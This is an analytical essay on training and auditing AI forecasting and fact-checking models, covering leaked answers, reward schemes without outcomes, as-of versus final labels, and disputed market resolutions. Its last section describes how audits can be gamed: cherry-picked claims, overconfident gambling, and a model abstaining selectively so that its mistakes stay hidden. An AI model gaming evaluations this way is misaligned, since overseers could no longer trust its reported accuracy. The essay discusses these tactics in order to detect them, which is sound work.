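A question can give away its answer if only one answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. In 2021, for example, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and "yes" could not yet have been confirmed. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

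Questions written from news articles can give away their answers. One was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the answer outright, despite instructions to avoid this. They had a model rewrite those passages and discarded questions that still gave the answer away. When they skipped this step, the model they trained got worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for hints.

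A model may also remember the outcome. In an example from *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a model reads a Federal Reserve statement from 2021. If its training data includes commentary from 2022, it can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring it from the statement. One check is to give the model only the date and ask what happened next. Telling it to forget doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which the Brier scores of models that pretended not to know outcomes differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know.

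Developers' stated cut-off dates are unreliable too, so Paleka and colleagues recommend testing only on events after the model's release. The 2026 result from Turtel and colleagues does not fully meet that standard, because its test questions start in February 2025 and the Qwen3 models came out that April. The model did poorly on the same questions before it was trained on outcomes, so memory probably did not help much, though the training could have taught it to use what it remembered.

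Even when each question is clean, training on one can reveal the answer to another. A model that learns who won an election can infer who won the earlier primaries. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but the model then always knows about events up to shortly before each question, so it gets little practice at predicting further ahead. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order.

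The surest remedy is to train on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and fills in the rewards as events resolve. A person or program must still determine the outcomes correctly. If 3% of the labels are wrong in each direction, a claim that is certainly true gets the label "true" 97% of the time, and the model learns to assign it a probability of 97% instead of 100%.

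### Who carried out an attack

Unlike most forecasting questions, disputes about the past often have no deadline and no agreed source that will settle them. Suppose a bomb destroys a pipeline and two armed groups blame each other. The guilty group may have planted false evidence, and the truth might emerge next week or never.

None of the forecasting experiments above tested models on claims like this. The closest evidence comes from Chandak and colleagues, whose training also improved calibration on SimpleQA and two sets of harder academic questions, without retrieved articles. But a model with well-calibrated confidence in its own answers may still be poor at judging other people's evidence, some of which is deliberately misleading.

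Some of the forecasting skill should still be useful, especially the improvement in reading articles that Ye and colleagues measured. Other parts won't carry over. On Mantic's test, a model that always answered 18.8%, the rate at which similar questions had resolved "yes" in the previous quarter, would have scored 22.3, almost half the trained model's score. But knowing that most dramatic events don't happen by their deadline doesn't help a model decide which group planted a bomb.

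A forecast about a disputed claim can have a different probability from the claim itself. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that Group A committed a crime. If it did, there is a 25% chance that a court will convict one of its members within a year, and if it didn't, the chance is 2%. The probability of a conviction is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 20%. A developer who labelled the claim false whenever the year ended without a conviction would train the model to assign the claim a probability of 20% when it should assign 80%. Training only on disputes that have been resolved avoids this mistake, but those disputes may not be typical.

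A direct test would use disputes over responsibility that a court or newly opened archive has since settled. Researchers would give a model only the evidence available at an early date and compare its probabilities before and after forecasting training. The disputes would have to be settled after the model's release, so collecting enough cases could take years.

### Rewards when there is no outcome

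Before a claim is settled, a developer can at least check whether a model's probabilities are consistent. If the model assigns a 70% probability to Group A having bombed the pipeline and 45% to Group A not having bombed it, the total is 115%, and a bettor could profit by betting against the model at those odds, whether or not Group A did it. A training reward could penalise the extra 15 percentage points.

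Chandak and colleagues measured a model's consistency on questions about events as late as 2028. Consistency improved overall after training on outcomes, although they hadn't rewarded it. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same model, reports that one measure of inconsistency fell by 75% for claims joined by "and" but rose by 46% for a claim and its opposite. The overall improvement on that measure is 15% in the post but 44% in the paper.

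Consistency can't distinguish truth from a coherent mistake, since 80% and 20% fit together just as well as 20% and 80%. Other methods therefore compare the model with other people or models:

- Predicting a later panel: the model earns more the closer it comes to the average probability that a panel of experts gives later.
- Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021: forecasters work in two separate groups, and each tries to predict the other group's median forecast. If they can't communicate, an honest estimate may be the best guess at what the others will say.
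- The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004: each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. Answers score well when they are more common than people predicted. People tend to treat their own view as evidence that others share it, so they should expect an honest answer to do well.
- Self-resolving prediction markets: Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters report in turn. The market may end at random after any report, and most participants are paid according to how close they came to the final one. The last forecaster has seen more information, so the final report stands in for the truth.

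To see how these can fail, suppose a widely read report blames Group A for the bombing, but its main source was invented and Group B was responsible. A careless model relies on the report and assigns an 80% probability to Group A, while a careful model detects the problem and assigns 20%. The experts trusted the report too, so the later panel's average, the other group's median and the market's final forecast are all 80%. For the truth serum, 80% of the experts answer "Group A", though they predicted that only 70% would. Each model gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability.

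All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better:

| Method | Careless model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: squared excess over 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Later panel: squared gap from 80% | 0 | 0.36 |
| Reciprocal scoring: squared gap from 80% | 0 | 0.36 |
| Truth serum: −ln(actual share ÷ predicted share) | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| Self-resolving market: cross-entropy with 80% | 0.50 | 1.33 |
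| Brier score, if the truth came out | 0.64 | 0.04 |

(The truth serum row leaves out a separate score for predicting the others' answers. Cross-entropy is the average logarithmic penalty if the final forecast of 80% were the true chance.)

Every method that compares the models with people gives the careless model a higher score. Under most of these methods, the careful model could avoid the penalty by predicting the experts' mistake, but this would train it to report what experts will say instead of what the evidence supports. The truth serum is a partial exception because it can reward a minority answer. If the experts had predicted that 90% of them would say "Group A" and only 80% did, the careful model's answer would have been the surprisingly common one.

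A later panel is more useful if it learns something new. If its members discovered that the source was invented and moved to 20%, the careful model would receive no penalty and the careless one would receive a penalty of 0.36. The self-resolving market also depends on later forecasters having new information. A forecaster who has only read more articles based on the false report adds nothing.

Good results from ordinary prediction markets don't show that markets without outcomes work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a prediction market that correctly predicted the results of 75% of attempts to replicate scientific studies. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders based on the final prices, but the traders had expected to be paid based on the replication results when they placed their bets. If they had known that prices would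 decide their pay, they might have tried to guess each other's bets instead.

Agreement with a crowd's forecasts can also be a poor target in practice. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that developers tuned a model's prompt to match the Metaculus crowd. The new prompt matched the crowd better than the old one but scored lower in a live tournament, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71. The reviewers list several possible reasons, including out-of-date crowd forecasts.

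As with split verdicts from fact-checkers, a developer can first test any of these substitutes on older claims that have since resolved.

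## Auditing past answers once claims resolve

When a claim resolves, a developer can also check what the model told people before anyone knew the answer, but only from a record made at the time. Asking the model again afterwards is a poor substitute, because a search may reveal the outcome and a newer version of the model may have been trained on it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) put 568 forecasting questions to three models and flagged 27.1% as probably leaked, because all three models had given the actual outcome a probability above 95%. Some of those questions may have been easy rather than leaked, and the models' answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

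### What to record when the model answers

Suppose a user asked a model on 15 June 2026 whether the United States and Iran had ended their war for good. The two governments had just announced an agreement. A usable record might look like this (the entries are invented):

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | "The United States and Iran have agreed to end their war permanently" |
| Date and time | 15 June 2026, 20:00 UTC |
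| Model | Exact version, instructions, search tool and confidence threshold |
| Evidence seen | Saved copies of six news reports, with the time each became public |
| Public answer | "It's too early to say. They have announced a deal but still have to negotiate a final one." |
| Probability | 40% |
| Resolution rule | True if, by 15 June, both governments had agreed to a text that ends hostilities with no expiry date |
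| Deadline | 31 December 2026, after which the claim counts as unresolved |

The record needs the version of the claim that the model judged, since the user may only have typed "is the war over?". It also needs copies of the evidence, because publishers edit pages. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) has a sensible rule for dating each piece of evidence, though the paper uses it to detect leakage. The checker treats a source's stated date as a candidate and looks for the earliest date on which the public could reliably have verified the information. If that date is uncertain, the checker uses the latest plausible one.

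Somebody has to write the resolution rule before the outcome is known, or they may pick the reading that makes the model look better. A developer can't do this for millions of conversations, but it could write rules for a random sample each day.

The probability matters most when the model abstains. Two models might abstain on the same 100 claims, half of which turn out to be true. One privately gave every claim a probability of 50%, while the other gave 90% to the claims that proved true and 10% to the rest. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, and with a threshold of 75% the second model should have given a verdict on every claim. Users of both models saw only "not enough information", so an auditor who has only the public answers can't tell the two apart. As-of labels would show whether the evidence was sufficient, but not whether the model's probabilities reflected that. The developer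 can keep these probabilities private, which avoids publishing, for example, a 30% chance that a named governor took a bribe.

### Was it justified, and was it right?

Each answer needs two scores. Comparing it with the as-of label shows whether the evidence justified it at the time, and comparing it with the final label shows whether it was right. Here are invented results for 100 verdicts on claims that later resolved:

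| | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Justified at the time | 70 | 6 |
| Not justified at the time | 14 | 10 |

The model gave 84 correct verdicts and 76 justified ones, but six of the justified verdicts were wrong. One of those six might have relied on an official document that later turned out to be forged. If the model's average confidence in its 76 justified verdicts was 92%, about six should be wrong, so there may be nothing to fix.

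The 14 lucky verdicts are more worrying. For example, the model might have called a bribery claim against a governor true because of an anonymous post, and a court later convicted the governor. An audit based only on outcomes would count this as a success and encourage more unjustified verdicts. The ten verdicts in the last cell were also unjustified, but they turned out to be wrong. The unjustified verdicts were therefore right 14 times out of 24, little better than chance.

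An abstention can also be justified or unjustified, but the final label can't make it right or wrong, because the model gave no verdict. Suppose the model had abstained on the bribery claim and recorded a probability of 30%. The as-of label was "not enough information", so the abstention was justified, and the conviction doesn't change that. The auditor can still score the 30% against the final label. The resulting Brier score of 0.49 is poor, but one outcome is weak evidence that 30% was a bad estimate. If none of the claims that the model put at 30% proved true, it was overestimating their probability and could probably have called many of them false.

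An abstention was unjustified if the evidence at the time was sufficient, even if new evidence later overturns the as-of label.

People who know about the conviction may find the anonymous post more convincing than it was. Labellers should therefore assign as-of labels from the saved evidence, without knowing the outcome or the model's answer.

### Claims that never resolve

Many claims never resolve, and the ones that do aren't a random sample. Suppose a model gives verdicts on 1,000 claims, 300 of the claims resolve, and 30 of those 300 verdicts (10%) are wrong. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 3% (30/1,000), if the other 700 verdicts are all right, to 73% (730/1,000), if they are all wrong. Auditors can narrow that range only with evidence or assumptions about the 700, however carefully they check the 300.

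Weighting is one way to add assumptions. Dated forecasts usually resolve and disputes about past events often don't, so the auditor counts each resolved verdict in proportion to the number of similar verdicts it has to represent:

| | Verdicts | Resolved | Wrong | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts | 300 | 240 | 12 (5%) | 300/240 = 1.25 | 15 |
| Disputes about the past | 700 | 60 | 18 (30%) | 700/60 ≈ 11.7 | 210 |
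| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30 (10%) | | 225 (22.5%) |

The estimate has more than doubled, from 10% to 22.5%. It is reliable only if, within each type of claim, the model was wrong as often on the claims that resolved as on those that didn't. That can easily be false. A leaked bank record can prove that a governor took a bribe, but hardly anything can prove that a governor never did, so most of the bribery claims that resolve will be true. A model that rates every accusation as true will then look accurate. Weighting can't correct this, because the claims that would show the model's mistakes never resolve.

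The weighted estimate is also imprecise. Of the 225 estimated errors, 210 are extrapolated from only 18 observed ones, so sampling error alone makes the 22.5% error rate uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

The timing of an audit can also bias its results. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved before their deadlines. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which can resolve early only as "yes". An audit in 2027 that included every resolved claim would count the long-range predictions that had come true and omit the ones that hadn't. Auditors can avoid this by counting a claim only once its deadline has passed, even if it resolved early.

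Scores against as-of labels don't have these problems, because labellers can judge a random sample of all 1,000 verdicts without waiting for outcomes. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, paid about $7.50 a claim to have three professional annotators judge claims against stored web pages. Disputed political claims would probably cost more to label, but labelling 1,000 verdicts would cost $75,000 even at ten times that price, which seems manageable.

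### How many claims an audit needs

An auditor who wants only the model's overall error rate on resolved claims doesn't need very many. If 10% of 300 verdicts are wrong, the 95% interval is about 3.4 percentage points either way. Comparing two parties takes far more, because both figures are uncertain. If the model is about 80% accurate on each party's claims and n verdicts resolve for each, the margin on the difference is

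1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

For n = 490 this is 0.05, or five percentage points. The last column gives the chance that an audit would detect a real gap of five points, such as 82.5% accuracy for one party and 77.5% for the other:

| Resolved verdicts per party | 95% margin on the difference | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±11 points | 14% |
| 490 | ±5 points | 50% |
| 1,000 | ±3.5 points | 80% |
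| 2,000 | ±2.5 points | 98% |

With 490 verdicts per party, an auditor would miss a real five-point gap half the time. A small audit that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the parties alike.

Auditors must collect even more claims than this. If the model gives a verdict on 60% of claims and 30% of those claims later resolve, auditors need about 5,600 claims from each party to get 1,000 resolved verdicts per party. An auditor who examines true and false claims separately, to catch a model that abstains selectively, needs enough of each.

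These figures also assume that the model's errors are independent, but one election can settle dozens of claims. If claims resolve in groups of ten and the correlation between errors within a group is 0.1, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many claims. A yearly audit might therefore measure a model's overall error rate well but need several years of claims to compare error rates between parties, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

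### Who decides that a claim has resolved

Fact-checkers can withdraw a verdict that looked final. In July 2014 John Kerry, then US secretary of state, said of Syria that "we got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out". Greenberg (2014), in *Kerry*, rated this Mostly True for PolitiFact, relying on reports from the international inspectors. PolitiFact withdrew the check on 5 April 2017, after a reported chemical attack in Syria, because it now had "many unanswered questions". An auditor who used the 2014 rating as a final label would have marked a model's answer of "true" as right for nearly three years and then had no label to check it against. Auditors therefore need to date even final labels and have a way to reopen them.

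PolitiFact changed its rating of Hillary Clinton's claim about classified e-mails from Half True to False after the FBI announced its findings in 2016. According to iMediaEthics' *Why PolitiFact Changed its Hillary Clinton Classified E-mails Fact Check*, the editors made an exception to their usual policy because they reasoned that Clinton would have had the information all along. That makes sense for judging what a politician should have known, but a model could not have read the FBI's findings before their release, so the as-of label for its answer could still be Half True while the final label is False.

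Prediction markets set their rules in advance, but traders still sometimes dispute the outcome. By 15 June 2026, traders on Polymarket had bet more than $345 million on whether and when the United States and Iran would sign a peace deal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). One contract required a "permanent peace deal" by that date. A memorandum declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations but gave the governments 60 days to negotiate a final agreement.

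Critics also argued that the formal signing came two days too late. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) quotes Donald Trump telling reporters on the day of the signing, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them".

Polymarket refers disputes to people who hold a cryptocurrency token called UMA, and the more tokens they commit, the more their votes count. These voters decided that the answer was "yes". Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* cites an analysis by a trader who lost money on the contract. By this trader's count, 565 people voted, but seven of them controlled just over half the votes, and at least three accounts linked to "yes" bets also voted "yes". The trader is not neutral, but the rules do allow people to vote on their own bets. Voters on the losing side forfeit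 tokens to the winners. Like reciprocal scoring, this rewards anyone who correctly predicts what the others will say, although it is meant to reward honesty.

A model that had given the claim a 30% probability would receive a Brier score of 0.49 under Polymarket's ruling and 0.09 if the critics were right. An auditor shouldn't copy a resolution from people with a financial stake in it. It would be better to have two people apply the written rule without seeing the model's answers, call in a third if they disagree, and report the results under both resolutions for claims that remain in dispute. If five of 300 resolutions are in dispute, the error rate can change by at most 1.7 percentage points.

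The rule should also specify whether the event or the evidence for it has to meet the deadline. Earlier that month, Polymarket had settled a contract on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin before 31 May. It settled the contract as "no", although traders argued that Strategy had sold some in time and disclosed the sale only afterwards.

Developers may prefer to have a program resolve claims, since it is cheap and cannot have bet on the outcome. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one such system. These errors matter most when the model being audited is accurate. If 3% of the final labels are wrong, a model that gets 5% of its verdicts wrong will appear to get 7.7% wrong.

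### Labels that go out of date

Some correct reference answers go out of date within a few years. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which researchers also use to test abstention. It covered only questions whose answers can change, such as which country has the most people. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to these questions no longer matched what the researchers' automated search found online. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini gave an up-to-date answer that the benchmark marked wrong 24% of the time. The search was right only about 90% of the time, so some of these mismatches are probably search errors.

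Niwa and colleagues addressed this problem by attaching a date to every label. Their Japanese benchmark contains 1,913 claims that AI models made when answering questions about misleading social media posts. Annotators judged each claim as of the day the researchers collected the evidence, unless the claim specified another time. The date matters because the answers to 46% of the questions can change. Giving models the date significantly changed the scores of three of the six tested and had little effect on the other three. Niwa and colleagues acknowledge that they will still have to update the evidence and labels periodically.

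The benchmark's method for combining annotators' judgements would need changing for an audit of abstention. If one annotator found that the evidence supported a claim and the other two chose "not enough information", the final label was "supported". That is sensible if the two had overlooked a passage, but if all three had read the same passage and two thought it too weak, the label discards the majority's judgement that a model should abstain. Few of the questions were about politics, so the benchmark is more useful as an example of record-keeping than as a test for political claims.

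Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, tried replacing old evidence with new. They searched Google again for claims in three datasets and looked for cases in which three AI models, given the new evidence, all contradicted the dataset's label. They attributed these to old evidence that was outdated or lacked context:

| Dataset | Claims tested | Contradicted labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
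| AVeriTeC | 500 | 57 | 11% |
| CoverBench | 733 | 73 | 10% |
| FACTors | 5,000 | 245 | 5% |

For example, the claim that ivermectin is a treatment for coronavirus was originally labelled "conflicting evidence", and trials in 2021 and 2022 then found no meaningful benefit. A dataset should keep both the 2020 label and the present label, "false", with their dates, because each is correct for its date.

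In another example, the new evidence made the label worse. The claim was that the US surgeon general had previously said masks don't protect the general public from coronavirus. The dataset labeled it true, but the models labeled it false when new evidence showed that officials had reversed their guidance. The label should have stayed true because the claim was about what the surgeon general said before the reversal.

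The counts therefore roughly indicate how many labels need review, not how many are wrong. (The paper's appendix also lists 245 contradictions for CoverBench, while the main text lists 73.) In a check of 100 cases, three people substantially agreed that the new evidence was better. But Eldifrawi and colleagues then deleted the contradicted claims, and their system's accuracy on AVeriTeC rose from 78% to 88%. Deleting 57 wrong answers would produce the same increase, since 390 right answers are 78% of 500 and 88% of 443. Removing the labels that models dispute always raises the models' measured accuracy, even if the models haven't improved.

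### What existing practice lacks

Public forecasting benchmarks come closest to a proper audit. ForecastBench collects probabilities before events happen and scores them afterwards, so it has dated answers and final labels. But it has no as-of labels and doesn't test whether a model should have given the public a verdict. Its questions also differ from what people ask chatbots. In the breakdown that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, half of the 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts, and only 335 concerned politics and governance.

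Fact-checkers keep a public record of their verdicts and correct it when they find mistakes. iMediaEthics reports that PolitiFact's policy discourages re-rating old claims because of new information. That protects the as-of labels, but it means nobody systematically adds the final ones. PolitiFact's *Corrections and Updates* page counts 705 checks by rating. The count isn't an error rate, because it mixes corrections with updates and depends on somebody noticing a problem. A random sample of old checks would be more informative.

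Under its *Corrections Policy*, the fact-checking site Lead Stories fixes spelling and style silently but adds a public note if a mistake affected the conclusion. A chatbot company could likewise publish a note when a claim resolves and contradicts a verdict it gave to many users, though those users may never see the note.

Full Fact's repeated questioning shows how public answers change, but it can't measure calibration without recorded probabilities. LiveFact has both kinds of label, but a model wrote its claims for the test. Combining the two approaches on a random sample of real questions, and recording probabilities, would supply most of what is missing.

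### Gaming an audit

A developer that chooses which claims to audit can raise its model's score by choosing easy ones. If a model is right on 95% of easy claims and 70% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy claims from 50% to 90% raises its overall accuracy from 82.5% to 92.5%. The Brier score, where lower is better, has the same weakness. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster who knows only how often each kind of event happens will score 0.25 on events that happen half the time but 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. Adding predictions that nothing dramatic will happen therefore improves a model's score. An outside auditor should draw the sample and report the results separately by type of claim.

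Calibration is even easier to game, since a model can achieve it by giving every claim the average probability. A more useful forecast can also look worse calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A model that gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else looks worse calibrated than one that gives every cardinal 1%. Its Brier score is better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099, so an auditor should report both measures.

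Competition between developers can also reward overconfidence. Suppose every claim in an audit depends on an election that either candidate is equally likely to win. A calibrated model assigns each claim a 50% probability and scores 0.25. A model that puts 100% on one candidate scores 0 or 1, averaging 0.5, which is much worse. But if several developers gamble this way and don't all pick the same candidate, one of them will finish first. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, since a gambler is unlikely to be lucky every time.

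A model could also abstain on claims that will be easy to check and give confident verdicts on those that will be hard to check, so that few of its mistakes come to light. For example, it might decline to predict next month's unemployment figure but say who ordered a killing. This needn't be deliberate, because training that penalises only errors on resolved claims would push a model the same way. An auditor can detect the pattern by comparing coverage on claims with and without a resolution date, when the evidence is equally strong. Recorded probabilities help auditors assess answers to the dated claims, and as-of labels help with claims that never resolve.

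A developer might also edit the log once it knows the outcomes. It could guard against suspicion of this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. The fingerprint can't show that the log was complete to begin with, but auditors could test this by asking the chatbot questions from ordinary accounts and later checking that the log includes all of those conversations.
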